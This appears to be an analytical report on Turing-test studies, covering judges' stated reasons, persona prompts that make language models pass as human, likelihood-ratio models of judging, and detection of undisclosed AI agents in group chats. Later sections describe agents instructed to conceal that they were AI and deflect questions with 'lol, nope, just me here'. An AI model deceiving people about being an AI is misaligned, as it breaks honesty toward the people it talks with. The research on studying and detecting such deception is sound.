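| Category of reason | Public two-party test (2023) | Preregistered two-party test (2024) | Three-party test (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic style | 35% | 43% | 27% |
| Socio-emotional cues | 27% | 24% | less common than style |
| Interactional dynamics | no such category | no such category | 23% |
| Knowledge and reasoning | few | 10% | much less common than style |

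Some of the fall from 43% to 27% in the first row may be due to relabelling rather than to style mattering less to judges in the three-party test, because the categories had changed. The "interactional dynamics" category covers remarks about how the exchange went, such as that a witness "kept avoiding questions" or that one conversation "went smoother". In the 2024 scheme, a smooth exchange counted as fluency, which belonged to linguistic style, and deflecting a question counted as being rude or defensive, which belonged to the socio-emotional category.

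The judges were also explaining different decisions. In a two-party test, a judge explains why they called a single witness human or machine, and Jones and Bergen used a separate list of reasons for each verdict. In a three-party test, a judge explains why they chose one witness over the other. A judge who picked witness A because witness B dodged questions may have noticed nothing humanlike about A.

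For the 2024 study, one of the researchers and an assistant each labelled 250 games, with 100 games in common. To measure agreement, they calculated the share of each coder's labels that the other had also chosen, then averaged the two figures. The result was 0.67 for the judges' questions but only 0.49 for their reasons. A score of 0.49 is about what the coders would get if each gave every explanation two labels and they agreed on one of them.

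That level of agreement is low, but it affects the broad categories less than the individual reasons. If one coder labels a remark "informal tone" and the other labels it "humanlike tone", their agreement falls but the total for linguistic style stays the same. The broad percentages are therefore probably more trustworthy than any ranking of individual reasons, and I would put little weight on whether informality came ahead of spelling errors.

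### Opposite reasons and wrong ones

A category such as "linguistic style" can also include opposite reasons. Judges called witnesses machines for being too formal or too informal, too wordy or too terse, too polite or too rude, and too ignorant or too knowledgeable. They also cited suspiciously perfect grammar, unconvincing mistakes, and replies that came too quickly or too slowly. Jones and Bergen infer that the right style is subtle and that no single style will convince every judge.

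A less flattering interpretation is that a judge who already has a feeling about a witness can nearly always find a fault to justify it, because there are so many opposite faults to choose from.

Confident judges could be badly wrong. In the 2024 study, one judge was 100% sure that GPT-3.5 was human because "he seems very down to earth and speaks naturally". More confident judges in that study were more often right about ELIZA but less often right about human witnesses.

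Judges picked ELIZA as the human in 31 of its 133 five-minute rounds in the three-party study. One explained that "they were sarcastic", and another wrote, "I don't think AI would be so rude". Given how ELIZA works, any sarcasm was the judge's interpretation. In the earlier public test, some judges had thought ELIZA was "too bad" to be a current AI. These judges expected a modern chatbot to be helpful, polite and talkative, and ELIZA was none of these. The applicants who took ELIZA for a person in 1991 had no such chatbot in mind.

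Some human witnesses in the public test pretended to be machines for fun. Some judges noticed the pretense and gave it as their reason for answering "human".

In *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, UC San Diego's announcement of the three-party results, Bergen says the models won by making mistakes like a human would, not by showing how much they knew. Some of the judges' reasons fit this explanation, including "they had a typo". But the persona prompt changed more than the number of mistakes, so mistakes may not fully explain the result.

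### Why did so few judges mention knowledge?

Jones and Bergen have suggested several reasons why judges focus on social and emotional traits. After the public test, they suggested that models might already be intelligent enough for judges to need other cues, or that people might simply notice these traits more. In the three-party paper, they add that because computers have become very good at logic and arithmetic, people may no longer regard those abilities as signs of a human and may now think that social intelligence is the hardest thing for a machine to imitate.

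A simpler possibility is that judges had little evidence about what witnesses knew. In the 2024 study, 13% of judges asked about knowledge or reasoning, and 10% of the reasons concerned it. The percentages have different bases, and a witness can reveal what it knows without being asked, but 10% doesn't look small next to 13%. This explanation fits the public test less well, since judges there asked about knowledge considerably more often but few gave it as a reason.

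Coders can still file a verdict prompted by a factual question under a different kind of reason. The judge who thought GPT-4 had taken a while to google Addis Ababa had presumably asked about the city. The judge cited the delay, which belongs with the reasons about reply speed, but it suggested a human only because the judge assumed that a machine would have known the answer.

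## Is it the persona or the model's ability that wins judges over?

Judges rarely cited knowledge or reasoning to explain their verdicts, but a model's ability could still have affected the result. The win rates are a more direct check, because Jones and Bergen tested the same model with different instructions and different models with the same instructions. Changing the instructions made a large difference every time, while changing the model mattered only in some comparisons.

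### What the persona prompt asked for

For the 2024 study, Jones and Bergen adapted Dragon, the best prompt in the 2023 public test. The prompt describes a sassy young person who has joined the game for fun and isn't trying very hard to convince anyone. This character rarely uses punctuation, gives a word or two where a full sentence would be normal, swears occasionally, and readily admits to being bad at maths. Slang should be very occasional, the personality subtle, and spelling mistakes rare at first, because the two people have only just met.

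The persona in the three-party study was an introverted 19-year-old who knew internet culture, had a dry sense of humour and limited knowledge, and wrote short replies with casual punctuation and some slang. Jones and Bergen chose it after an exploratory study of five prompts and seven models, in which this prompt and the models GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1 did best.

The prompt for the models without a persona gave them the goal of convincing the judge, the rules, a description of the chat window, recent news and things that participants would know, such as the pay or the current psychology courses, but it didn't say what sort of person to be.

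### The same model with and without the persona

The persona, which doubled GPT-4.5's win rate from 36% to 73%, also raised LLaMa-3.1's from 38% to 56%. It helped both models with both groups of judges:

| Model | Judges | With persona | Without persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | undergraduates | 69% of 107 rounds | 28% of 65 |
| GPT-4.5 | Prolific | 76% of 147 | 42% of 76 |
| LLaMa-3.1 | undergraduates | 45% of 108 | 26% of 53 |
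| LLaMa-3.1 | Prolific | 65% of 139 | 47% of 70 |

The Prolific judges did not reliably beat chance even against the models without a persona. But with only about 70 rounds per model, the observed rates of 42% and 47% are compatible with true rates in the thirties, so this is weak evidence that the models could pass without a persona.

GPT-4o seems to have depended on the persona even more, although the evidence comes from two different tests. In Jones and Bergen's two-party test with undergraduates, GPT-4o had the persona, and d′ was about −0.19. In the three-party test it had no persona, and undergraduates picked it as the human in only 9 of 54 rounds, a d′ of about 1.37.

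Without a persona, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, in either group. But the groups were small, and if we combine them, GPT-4.5's lead of 36% to 23% is unlikely to be chance (p ≈ 0.03).

Jones and Bergen think a model that needs a persona can still count as passing. Every program, including ELIZA, runs on instructions that somebody wrote, and a language model with no instructions would admit to being an AI. Developers could also train the behaviour into a model instead of prompting for it, as Hasan, Zhao and Hoque (2026) do in *HAL*.

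The researchers think the failures without a persona are informative. Without one, GPT-4.5 had the goal and the background information but didn't work out how to behave. In the announcement from UC San Diego, Bergen says that models can appear humanlike but may be less able "to figure out what it would take". The researchers worked that out for the models, using what they had learnt from years of transcripts and failed prompts.

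### The same persona with different models

In the public test, Jones and Bergen gave four of their prompts to both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The last row of this table adds the 2024 study, which used the revised version of Dragon:

| Prompt | GPT-3.5 pass rate | GPT-4 pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Dragon | 14% of 28 games | 50% of 855 |
| November | 20% of 79 | 31% of 446 |
| Juliet | 14% of 21 | 24% of 68 |
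| Victor | 5% of 21 | 17% of 35 |
| Revised Dragon (2024) | 50% of 101 | 54% of 100 |

GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 with all four of the 2023 prompts, but only the Dragon result is convincing by itself. Even with only 28 games, GPT-3.5's true pass rate was probably no higher than about 31%. The gap is just as wide among judges playing their first game, at 16% for GPT-3.5 and 51% for GPT-4.

The gap between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 nearly disappeared in 2024, because GPT-3.5's pass rate more than tripled while GPT-4's hardly changed. New judges can't easily explain that, since they would have affected both models. Jones and Bergen describe their changes to the prompt as slight. They used a January 2024 release of GPT-3.5, which may have followed the prompt better than the version in the public test, but that is a guess.

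The difference between the two models in the 2024 study could plausibly be anywhere from a 10-point lead for GPT-3.5 to a 17-point lead for GPT-4, so the result doesn't show that they were equally good. It rules out a gap as large as the public test's 36 points, but not a moderate one.

The three-party study found a moderate gap between GPT-4.5 and LLaMa when both used the same persona, with GPT-4.5 judged human 73% of the time and LLaMa 56%. Without a persona, the rates were 36% for GPT-4.5 and 38% for LLaMa. GPT-4.5 was ahead only with the persona, and it gained about twice as much from it as LLaMa did. If the rounds are treated as independent, which is only roughly true, a difference that large in the persona's effect would arise by chance about one time in a hundred.

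GPT-5 is a newer and much stronger model than LLaMa, but with the same persona it did only slightly better in the 15-minute games, so its extra ability helped very little there.

### Ability may be needed without being a cue

A model's ability may help it pass a Turing test by letting it play the character in the persona prompt, rather than by impressing judges directly. The model has to follow many instructions at once, and some are hard to reconcile, such as having a compelling personality without seeming to force it. It also has to stay in character while answering questions nobody prepared it for.

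In preliminary trials for *AI-Driven Agents with Prompts Designed for High Agreeableness*, León-Domínguez, Flores-Flores and colleagues (2024) found that ChatGPT drifted from its instructions as the conversation went on, so they repeated the instructions before every reply. A judge talking to a drifting model might notice the change in tone. The judge would then be reacting to an inconsistent character, even though the underlying cause was the model's limited ability.

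If ability matters only because a model needs it to play the character, it should make little difference when there is no character to play, or once a model can play the character well enough. The first prediction fits GPT-4.5 and LLaMa, which performed about equally without the persona. The second fits the near-ties between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2024 and between LLaMa and GPT-5. On this account, GPT-3.5 scored 14% in the public test because it couldn't yet play the character well enough.

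This is an explanation after the fact, though, and the models differ in more than ability. OpenAI and Meta trained them on different data and gave them different conversational styles, so GPT-4.5's tone may just suit the persona of a dry, introverted teenager.

Researchers could test the explanation without running new games, because the transcripts of the three-party study are public. They could ask people who don't know the verdicts to rate how well each witness kept to the persona. If ability helps only by making a model better at keeping to the persona, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa should win equally often in conversations with equal ratings. If GPT-4.5 still won more often, judges would have to be responding to something else about it.

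### Which part of the persona matters?

In the public test, Jones and Bergen made one attempt to isolate a single feature of the persona, by changing how many spelling and grammar errors GPT-4 was supposed to make:

| Character | Fewer errors | More errors |
|---|---|---|
| Sardonic | none: 20% of 90 games | few: 24% of 90 |
| TikTok user, first version | some: 12% of 16 | many: 39% of 90 |
| TikTok user, second version (Dragon) | few: 35% of 57 | some: 50% of 855 |

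The pass rate was higher with more errors in all three pairs. But the difference in the first row is about four games, and the 12% in the second row is two games out of 16. The pattern also doesn't hold across rows. With "some" errors, one version of the TikTok user had a pass rate of 12% and the other 50%. When the researchers turned the first version into the second, they asked for fewer errors and less informality, yet the pass rate rose from 39% to 50%.

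A bigger problem is that the software gave more games to versions with good records, so a version that lost its first few games by bad luck had little chance to recover, while one that started well kept playing until its pass rate settled near the true value. This makes the less successful versions look worse than they are, and in two of the three pairs the version with fewer errors had few games.

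Dragon also faced less experienced judges. First-time players judged 83% of its games but only 20% of those played by GPT-4 with the November prompt, and judges in this test became more accurate with practice. Dragon led November by 19 points overall but by only 8 points (51% against 43%) among first-time players, so part of its success was probably due to its inexperienced judges.

A comparison of temperatures in the same test shows how misleading such gaps can be. Temperature controls how random a model's word choices are. The Dragon prompt had a pass rate of 50% at one temperature and 30%, over 80 games, at a slightly lower one. This gap is bigger than the one between "few" and "some" errors, but temperature made no consistent difference with the other prompts. Either temperature matters only for this character, or the uneven allocation of games produced much of the gap.

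León-Domínguez and colleagues tried to vary a single personality trait. They gave GPT-4o three characters, all young women from Monterrey, Mexico, with high, neutral or low agreeableness. Each of 102 students talked to all three for five minutes. The most agreeable character had a pass rate of about 64%, and the other two were also above 50%. The gap between the highest and lowest rates was therefore less than 14 points, which is borderline evidence of a difference at best with 102 judges.

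The characters also differed in name and life story, not just in agreeableness. The agreeable character's settings even included fairly high scores for finding fault with others and for being cold and aloof. No human witnesses took part, so we can't tell whether 64% is high or whether these students would have said "human" to nearly everyone.

The persona in the three-party study may have changed the timing as well as the writing. The software waited longer before sending longer messages, so a persona that shortens replies also speeds them up and leaves time for more of them. A judge who says one conversation "went smoother" could be describing the character, the wording or the pace.

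Researchers could separate these features by splitting the persona into parts, such as short replies, casual punctuation, slang, humour and limited knowledge, and switching each one on or off at random in every round. With 1,000 rounds, roughly the size of the three-party study, each part would appear in about half of them. That is enough to measure the part's average effect to within about 6 percentage points either way.

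Averages might not be enough, however. In the public test, Jones and Bergen found that small edits often had unexpected, non-additive effects. For example, making the first TikTok character less informal seemed to help, but similar edits to other prompts didn't. Slang might help only when replies are short, or errors only when the character isn't supposed to know much. Measuring combinations like these would take many more rounds.

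### Are the models winning with cheap tricks?

Many of the instructions in the persona prompt are superficial, so one objection is that the models pass by using tricks, such as slang and careless punctuation, that judges don't expect from an AI. Jones and Bergen accept that the judges' stated reasons partly support this, since so many were about style. But they reply that tricks can't fully explain the models' success. In a three-party test, the judge compares the machine directly with a person, so the machine has to do more than seem plausible. To win most of its rounds, it must seem more human than half of the people it meets. They conclude that tricks alone aren't enough for a model to succeed, although it can fail for superficial reasons.

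The reply answers one version of the objection, that a model wins only because judges accept anyone who makes a typo. In a three-party test, that leniency would help the human witness too.

Beating a real person in a direct comparison doesn't show why the model seemed more human. If both witnesses talk sensibly and the judge picks whichever one writes more casually, a model instructed to write casually would beat most people. Winning doesn't always take much ability, either, since ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot, beat a real person in 23% of its rounds.

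Evidence from people who only read transcripts raises the same doubt. Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*, found that these readers judged the best GPT-4 witness to be human more often than they did real people. The readers couldn't ask questions, so a machine can be judged human more often than people are without being questioned by the person judging it. But transcripts contain opinions and jokes as well as typing habits, so this doesn't prove that the readers relied on surface features.

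Jones and Bergen are probably right that tricks alone don't win, but the better evidence is GPT-3.5, which used the Dragon prompt's lowercase and slang in the public test and was judged human only 14% of the time. Sensible conversation wasn't enough either, since GPT-4o could hold one without a persona, yet judges picked it about as rarely as they picked ELIZA. The models that passed had both a persona and the ability to hold a conversation, so the tricks could still decide which witness wins when both can converse.

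The answer also depends heavily on what counts as a mere trick. Typing in lowercase surely does, but keeping up a believable dry personality for 15 minutes is closer to a social skill. To separate their effects, researchers could use simple software to remove capitals and some punctuation from GPT-4.5's replies without the persona, and to add typing errors. If the win rate rose from 36% to near 73%, surface features would explain most of the persona's effect.

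The human witnesses were also at a disadvantage, because they had no tested character to play. Jones and Bergen acknowledge that people might have matched GPT-4.5 if they had also been told to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang, but the researchers did not test this.

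## Why can showing knowledge make a partner look like a machine?

The persona prompts in Jones and Bergen's tests gave the models a character who knows little and is bad at maths. Turing proposed something similar in 1950, in reply to the objection that a judge could set a machine sums and unmask it by its "deadly accuracy". He suggested that the machine should make mistakes chosen to confuse the judge.

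In one of the sample exchanges in Turing's paper, the judge asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764. The witness pauses for about 30 seconds and answers 105621, but the right answer is 105721. The witness seems to have forgotten to carry a one, as a person might. Turing added that a faulty machine would probably reveal itself by making an unsuitable sort of mistake. Eugene Goostman's suggestion that a camel might have three legs was such a mistake, because hardly any 13-year-old would make it.

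Turing also described how a machine could imitate another's errors. He imagined a digital computer trying to pass for a differential analyser, a calculating machine whose answers are slightly inexact. When the judge asks for the value of pi, the computer picks at random from 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, choosing 3.14 about 55% of the time. If the analyser's answers vary in the same way, the judge can't identify the computer from any single answer. A machine imitating a person would likewise need to make mistakes on the same things as people, and about as often.

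### The Shakespeare expert

People can also be too accurate. Cynthia Clay, one of the two human witnesses at the 1991 Loebner Prize, was a writer whom the organisers chose because she knew so much about Shakespeare. Seibel, who interviewed her, writes that nearly all the judges asked for her favourite play, and that she named a different one each time to keep herself interested. She warned them that it is bad luck to name "the Scottish play" and told them that the s sounds in Lady Macbeth's speeches make the character seem "snaky".

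Shieber reports that three of the ten judges took Clay for a computer, at least one of them because they thought no human would have "that amount of knowledge about Shakespeare". Discover also reports three, but Seibel says two, and Epstein, the organiser, wrote in 1992 that two judges had mistaken a human witness for a computer. Only one judge's reason survives, so the others may have had different ones.

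That reason fit the programs in the contest poorly, since one of them couldn't answer a question about what gin is made of. Detailed, relevant answers were good evidence that day that a partner was human. The judge seems to have compared Clay with an imagined computer, something like an electronic encyclopaedia, rather than with the programs at the other terminals.

Such an image might come from the machines people have already come across. Turing's paper suggests that people generalize from these machines, mostly without noticing. In 1991, most of the public had come across computers that stored records or did sums, but few had seen one that tried to hold a conversation. The contest's rules also kept Clay on a single topic, so the judges saw little of her apart from her expertise.

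### Other people whom judges took for machines

Judging a real person to be a machine is called the confederate effect, after an older word for the human witnesses. It is the reverse of the ELIZA effect, and it is common. Judges in the 2024 two-party study called a third of the human witnesses machines. At the 2003 Loebner Prize, each of the two human witnesses received the score for "definitely a machine" from two judges.

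Huma Shah and Kevin Warwick have published many transcripts of such mistakes, some from a day of Turing tests at Bletchley Park in June 2012. In *Intelligent Agents*, they describe 180 five-minute tests with 30 judges, five programs and 25 human witnesses.

Warwick was one of the human witnesses, and none of his six judges classified him as human. When one of them wrote "I'm good", Warwick asked whether that was a name, as in *The Good Life*, a British sitcom about a couple called Tom and Barbara Good. The judge didn't know the programme and decided that Warwick was definitely a machine. In *The Future of Human-Machine Communications*, Warwick and Shah think the judge may have made this error because the two lacked shared knowledge. To a judge who missed the reference, Warwick's joke would have looked like ELIZA wrongly applying one of its keyword rules.

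Clay's judge recognised her knowledge and thought there was too much of it, whereas Warwick's judge probably didn't recognise his remark as knowledge at all. Something similar may have happened to a man who talked to a teenage judge about electronic music and the film *Ghost in the Shell*. She took him for a machine, and Warwick and Shah attributed this to a generation gap.

But obscure references don't always count against a witness. One of the programs at Bletchley Park mentioned a band called Dread the Fear, and its judge was certain that it was human. Warwick and Shah say that its apparent knowledge of the band probably convinced the judge. However, the judge had already written that the program sounded "suspiciously human" after it made a Monty Python joke, so mentioning the band may have made little difference. Unfamiliar knowledge is also a less convincing explanation if it can account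 for judges mistaking people for machines as well as the reverse.

Human witnesses can also be mistaken for machines when they reveal too little. A person at Bletchley Park claimed to have no name and not to recall ever going to school or working for a living, and the judge, not unreasonably, decided this was a machine. Shah and Warwick report in *Distinguishing AI from Male/Female Dialogue* that a judge at the 2008 Loebner Prize took an international student for a machine because the student "missed some questions". When the judge asked what his favourite film was, the student had asked the same question back.

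Both academics and members of the public made these errors. Shah and Warwick (2010), in *Hidden interlocutor misidentification in practical Turing Tests*, report that the philosopher Luciano Floridi and his students, invited as judges, mistook humans for machines and machines for humans, and were right less than 56% of the time.

The published transcripts are a selection, so we can't use them to estimate how often knowledge causes the confederate effect. They show that a person can look like a machine for opposite reasons, and any explanation has to account for this.

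### Comparing a partner with a person and with a machine

One explanation is that judges compare a witness with their picture of a machine as well as their picture of a person. A normal human reply may therefore be useless as evidence if a machine would say the same thing, and even a reply few people would give may be good evidence of a person if a machine would almost never give it.

The likelihood ratio puts this into a formula:

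likelihood ratio = P(cue | human) / P(cue | machine)

The top line is the probability that a human witness would show the cue, and the bottom line is the probability that a machine would. A ratio above 1 favours "human", a ratio below 1 favours "machine", and a ratio of 1 favours neither. By Bayes' rule, the judge should multiply their starting odds by the ratio. If a human and a machine seemed equally likely at first, a ratio of 4 makes the odds 4 to 1 for a human, or an 80% chance.

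Here is how the value of an answer changes as machines improve. All the numbers are invented:

| What the witness does | Humans who do it | Machines that do it | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers an easy question correctly (weak machine) | 80% | 20% | 4 | 80% |
| Answers it correctly (machine as good as people) | 80% | 80% | 1 | 50% |
| Answers it correctly (machine almost never wrong) | 80% | 99% | 0.81 | 45% |
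| Answers it wrongly (machine almost never wrong) | 20% | 1% | 20 | 95% |
| Answers a specialist question correctly (expert machine) | 2% | 90% | 0.02 | 2% |

Knowledge makes a witness look like a machine mainly when few people have it. Clay looked like a machine to her judge, who thought few people would know Shakespeare as well as she did. A correct answer to an easy question is only weak evidence that the witness is a machine, even when the machine is better than people at answering, because most people would get it right too. A wrong answer is then strong evidence that the witness is human, unless the machine has been told to make mistakes.

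Typing errors lose their value as evidence of a human in the same way. In the invented example near the start of this report, the ratio for an error is 4 under the machine's original instructions. If the machine made errors as often as people do, the ratio would be 1. Under the rewritten instructions it is 0.67, so an error should make the judge lean slightly towards "machine".

By the time of the Bletchley Park tests, arithmetic questions had already lost most of their value for telling people from programs, although the programs couldn't have matched a person's general knowledge. Warwick and Shah observe that such questions lead both people and programs to pretend they can't answer, so a judge who asks for the square root of 7 and gets a refusal learns very little.

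The formula can describe the real frequencies or the ones a judge believes in. The real ratio determines cue validity, and the believed ratio should determine cue use. These ratios pointed in opposite directions for Clay's judge, who thought only a computer could give expert answers, although a person gave them in that contest.

A judge can multiply the ratios of several cues if the cues are independent, so three cues with a ratio of 4 each would make the odds 64 to 1. But a single persona prompt can produce lowercase, slang and spelling mistakes together, and a judge who treats these as three separate pieces of evidence will be far too confident.

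### Why did some judges choose ELIZA?

The judge in the three-party test who chose ELIZA as the human because "I don't think AI would be so rude" was commenting on the denominator of the ratio, which is how likely an AI is to be rude. That reasoning can hold even if most people are polite. If 5% of people and 0.5% of AI systems would be rude in such a conversation, rudeness would be rare in both groups but ten times as common among people.

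Being friendly and sensible may not have helped the person on the other side of the screen much. If the judge expects both people and modern chatbots to behave that way, the behaviour is about equally likely from either (a likelihood ratio close to 1), and the judge picks the rude witness as the human.

Some judges similarly thought ELIZA was "too bad" to be an AI and concluded that it was more likely to be a deliberately uncooperative person. Jones and Bergen also point out that ELIZA's evasive replies kept it from giving incorrect information or revealing obscure knowledge.

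These explanations are evidence that some judges thought about what an AI would do, but we can't tell from them how many did. Judges chose ELIZA as the human in 23% of the five-minute rounds, and the same figure would result if nearly half of them guessed at random and the rest were always right.

### One word to prove you are human

In *A Minimal Turing Test*, McCoy and Ullman (2018) reduced the conversation to a single word. They asked people recruited online to imagine standing before a judge alongside a smart robot. Each would give one word from an English dictionary, and the judge would use the words to decide which was human. The one judged human would live, and the other would die.

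After exclusions, 936 people gave 428 different words. The most common was "love", given by 134 people, followed by "compassion" (33), "human" (30) and "please" (25). Many others chose words about bodily functions, swearing, religion or food.

Few people tried to prove that they could think. Three raters sorted the words by whether they related to experience, such as feeling pain or joy, or to agency, which covers thinking, planning and self-control. About 40% of participants had given an experience word and only 7% an agency word. The raters often disagreed, but the gap is wide. The instructions may have contributed to the gap by describing the robot as smart, which gave participants little reason to offer intelligence as proof of being human.

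In a second study, McCoy and Ullman took the most frequent word from each of ten groups of related words and made all 45 possible pairs. They showed 2,084 other people one pair each and asked which word came from the human. The most successful word was "poop". "Love", "mercy" and "compassion" also did well, while "human" did badly and "robot" did worst.

A word's popularity correlated only weakly with its success (0.18, across only ten words). McCoy and Ullman suggest that judges distrusted "human" because a robot could easily think of such an obvious answer. If so, the 30 people who chose it had considered which word fits a human but not whether it also fits a robot.

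McCoy and Ullman define the strength of a word, F, as its likelihood ratio, the probability that a human would give it divided by the probability that a robot would. If A and B are equally likely to be the human, an ideal judge calculates:

odds that A is the human = F(A's word) / F(B's word)

The judge should therefore choose whoever gave the stronger word. The same calculation applies to a three-party Turing test, except that the judge compares whole conversations instead of single words.

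If every word has a fixed strength, judges' preferences shouldn't run in a circle, with "poop" beating "love", "love" beating "mercy" and "mercy" beating "poop". McCoy and Ullman found no circles among the statistically significant preferences, a result that would occur by chance less than 0.1% of the time. This supports the idea that judges rank words on a single scale, but the scale could be something other than the likelihood ratio, such as how funny or likeable the words are.

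Every word in the study came from a person, so the results measure what people believed about humans and robots before ChatGPT and do not test whether they could recognize a real machine. The threat of death probably led some participants to choose words like "mercy" and "please".

### Do judges simply like warmth?

A simpler explanation is that judges like warm, informal partners and judge the partners they like to be human. This fits the success of the words "love" and "compassion", and informality could explain the success of "poop". It also fits the success of the agreeable character in León-Domínguez and colleagues' experiment, although that evidence was borderline.

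Likeability explains less well why some judges chose ELIZA for being rude or sarcastic, or why some called witnesses machines for being too polite. Clay's case is also hard to explain this way, if we assume that an enthusiastic conversation about Shakespeare was pleasant. Complaints that a witness was too informal are easier to explain, since forced slang isn't likeable either.

The likelihood-ratio explanation handles these cases better, but its greater flexibility is a weakness. Almost any verdict fits it if we suppose that the judge had suitable beliefs about machines. To test it properly, researchers would first have to ask judges how often they expect people and AI systems to be rude, mistype or know obscure facts. If the explanation is right, their verdicts should then depend on both estimates, not just on the one for people or on how much they liked the witness.

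The two explanations also lead to different predictions. Suppose that popular chatbots become sarcastic and start typing in lowercase. If judges use likelihood ratios, these habits should gradually stop looking human as judges learn how the new chatbots behave, and careful punctuation might start to look human. If judges just like warmth and informality, they should judge a warm, casual witness to be human as often as before.

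Repeating the Minimal Turing Test would be an easy way to look for such a change. Many people have now used chatbots that write fluently about love and compassion but are rarely crude. If this has changed how people picture a machine, judges should choose "love" over "poop" as the human's word less often than they did in 2018. If judges have a stable preference for warm words, the rate should be about the same. Other things have also changed since 2018, so a shift would be suggestive at best.

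An experiment could be more decisive. One group would spend an hour with a rude AI assistant and another with a polite one, and then both would judge the same transcripts. If judges compare witnesses with the machines they know, the first group should be less likely to take rudeness as a sign of a human. If judges only favor partners they like when deciding who is human, the two groups should reach similar verdicts.

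## Do the cues judges use really separate humans from machines?

Researchers have tested which cues are valid by comparing the contents of conversations with whether each partner was a human or a machine. Software given the same conversations distinguished humans from machines far better than the judges did. The judges overlooked some of the most useful cues and took others as signs of the opposite.

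### AI teammates nobody had mentioned

In the group chats that Yan and colleagues studied, each team had ten minutes to rank items salvaged from an imaginary plane crash, decide how a self-driving car should act when it can't save everyone, or make up the plot of a film. A team of three could include one AI agent, two or none. The researchers told participants that they would be working with other participants and said nothing about AI. When the time came to judge their teammates, participants could answer "not sure" as well as "human" or "AI":

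| Teammate | Judged "AI" | Judged "human" | "Not sure" |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI (685 judgments) | 217 | 358 | 110 |
| Human (887 judgments) | 245 | 495 | 147 |

Participants labeled 32% of the AI agents "AI", but also 28% of the people. When they committed to an answer, they were right 54% of the time. If they had always answered "human" in those cases, they would have been right 56% of the time, because more of the teammates were people. Their d′, a measure of how well they told the two apart, was 0.117, with a margin of error from −0.007 to 0.257. They may have had a slight ability to tell, but not a large one.

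Participants' ratings suggest a slight ability to distinguish AI agents from people. On a seven-point scale of humanness, they rated the agents 5.10 on average and the people 5.40, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. But the difference is less than a fifth of a standard deviation, so a rating is almost no help in telling whether a particular teammate was an AI.

Yan and colleagues also calculated a separate d′ for each participant, found that these averaged about zero, and concluded that everyone was similarly bad at the task. The data don't support that conclusion, because each participant judged only two teammates, which is too few to tell skill from luck.

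The lack of a warning also matters. A judge in a Turing test knows that a machine may be present and can question it, whereas these participants were busy with a task and had to think back over the chat when asked about it. Yan and colleagues accept that a warning might have changed the result. Their study is good evidence that people don't notice AI teammates they aren't looking for, but weaker evidence about how well people could spot them if they were looking.

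### How much did the conversations give away?

Yan and colleagues then tested how well software could identify the agents from the same chats. For each teammate, they measured ten features, such as average reply time, variety of vocabulary and positivity of tone. They fed these into a logistic regression, a formula that weights each feature, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability that the teammate is an AI. They used 149 teams of two people and one agent, fitting the weights on some teams and testing them on others.

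They scored the formula by its AUC, or "area under the curve". The curve shows how many AIs a detector catches, and how many people it wrongly accuses, as its cut-off for saying "AI" moves from strict to lenient. The area under it has a simpler meaning. If we pick one AI and one human at random, the AUC is the probability that the detector gives the AI the higher score:

AUC = P(score of a random AI > score of a random human)

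Suppose a detector gives two AIs scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two people scores of 0.6 and 0.2. The AI has the higher score in three of the four possible AI-person pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. A detector that guesses would get 0.5, and a perfect one would get 1.

The formula's AUC was 0.983. When Yan and colleagues used it to pick the most suspicious member of each team, it identified the agent in 95% of teams, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. It did just as well without timing information (97%), so the agents' words were enough to identify them.

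The AUC compares one AI with one human, so it converts to d′ in the same way as accuracy in a three-party test: d′ = √2 · z(AUC). The formula's AUC of 0.983 corresponds to a d′ of about 3.0, and the participants' d′ of 0.117 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.53.

One check suggests that the method slightly inflated the AUC. When the researchers shuffled the "AI" labels at random within teams, the average AUC should have been close to 0.5, but it was 0.585, which is still far below 0.983.

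But the formula had an advantage over the participants. It was trained on hundreds of teammates whose identities were labelled, and every agent it had to find followed one of the same two sets of instructions. The participants had no labelled examples. Yan and colleagues tested the formula on new teams but not on agents with new instructions, so a detector trained on these two characters might fail on a third. The result shows that the chats contained enough information to identify the agents, but not that a person could have known in advance which features to look for.

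### A cue that judges read backwards

The same features can be used to predict the participants' verdicts, which allows a direct comparison between cue use and cue validity. In this table, based on the analyses by Yan and colleagues, each figure is the change in the odds when a feature is one standard deviation higher and the others stay the same:

| Feature of the teammate's messages | Odds that participants said "AI" | Odds that the teammate was an AI |
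|---|---|---|
| More conversational words | 21% lower | 11 times as high |
| Slower replies | 19% lower | no reliable link |
| More positive tone | no reliable link | 3 times as high |
| More varied vocabulary | no reliable link | 46% higher |
| More function words, such as "the" and "of" | no reliable link | 75% lower |

The first row is the clearest case of people drawing the wrong conclusion from a cue. Conversational words, a category in the word-counting program LIWC, include texting slang and words such as "yeah" and "um". Participants were less likely to suspect that a teammate was an AI if the teammate used many of these words, but such teammates were much more likely to be AIs. The direction of this relationship is not in doubt, though the true figure for the "11 times" could be anywhere from about 3 to 36.

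The agents' instructions probably explain this. Yan and colleagues told them to use casual language in at least 90% of their messages, make small mistakes in about 30%, and sometimes write in lowercase. If anyone asked whether they were an AI, they were to deflect with something like "lol, nope, just me here". The researchers chose these habits because people often take them as signs of an ordinary online chat, but the agents seem to have overdone them and sounded chattier than the people.

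Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman argued in a 2023 paper that people rely on flawed rules of thumb to recognise AI-generated language. Yan and colleagues cite it as evidence that people judge by shallow features of the language, which are often poor indicators of who wrote it. Their own study extends the argument to live group conversation.

Reply time was another poor guide. Words such as "fast" and "quick" were typical of participants' explanations when they suspected an AI or made a mistake. But nothing in the agents' design made them fast, since each one checked the chat about every 25 seconds and then wrote something only half the time. In the mixed teams, reply time was not reliably related to who was an AI. Across all the teams, slower teammates were more likely to be AIs, but that comparison is less trustworthy because the teams contained different numbers of agents.

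Participants made no detectable use of the other three features. Some would have been hard to use. Few people, for example, could track how often a teammate writes "the" while also deciding which items to save. Positive tone is easier to notice, and it was a good cue even though half of the agents had instructions to be critical and dismissive.

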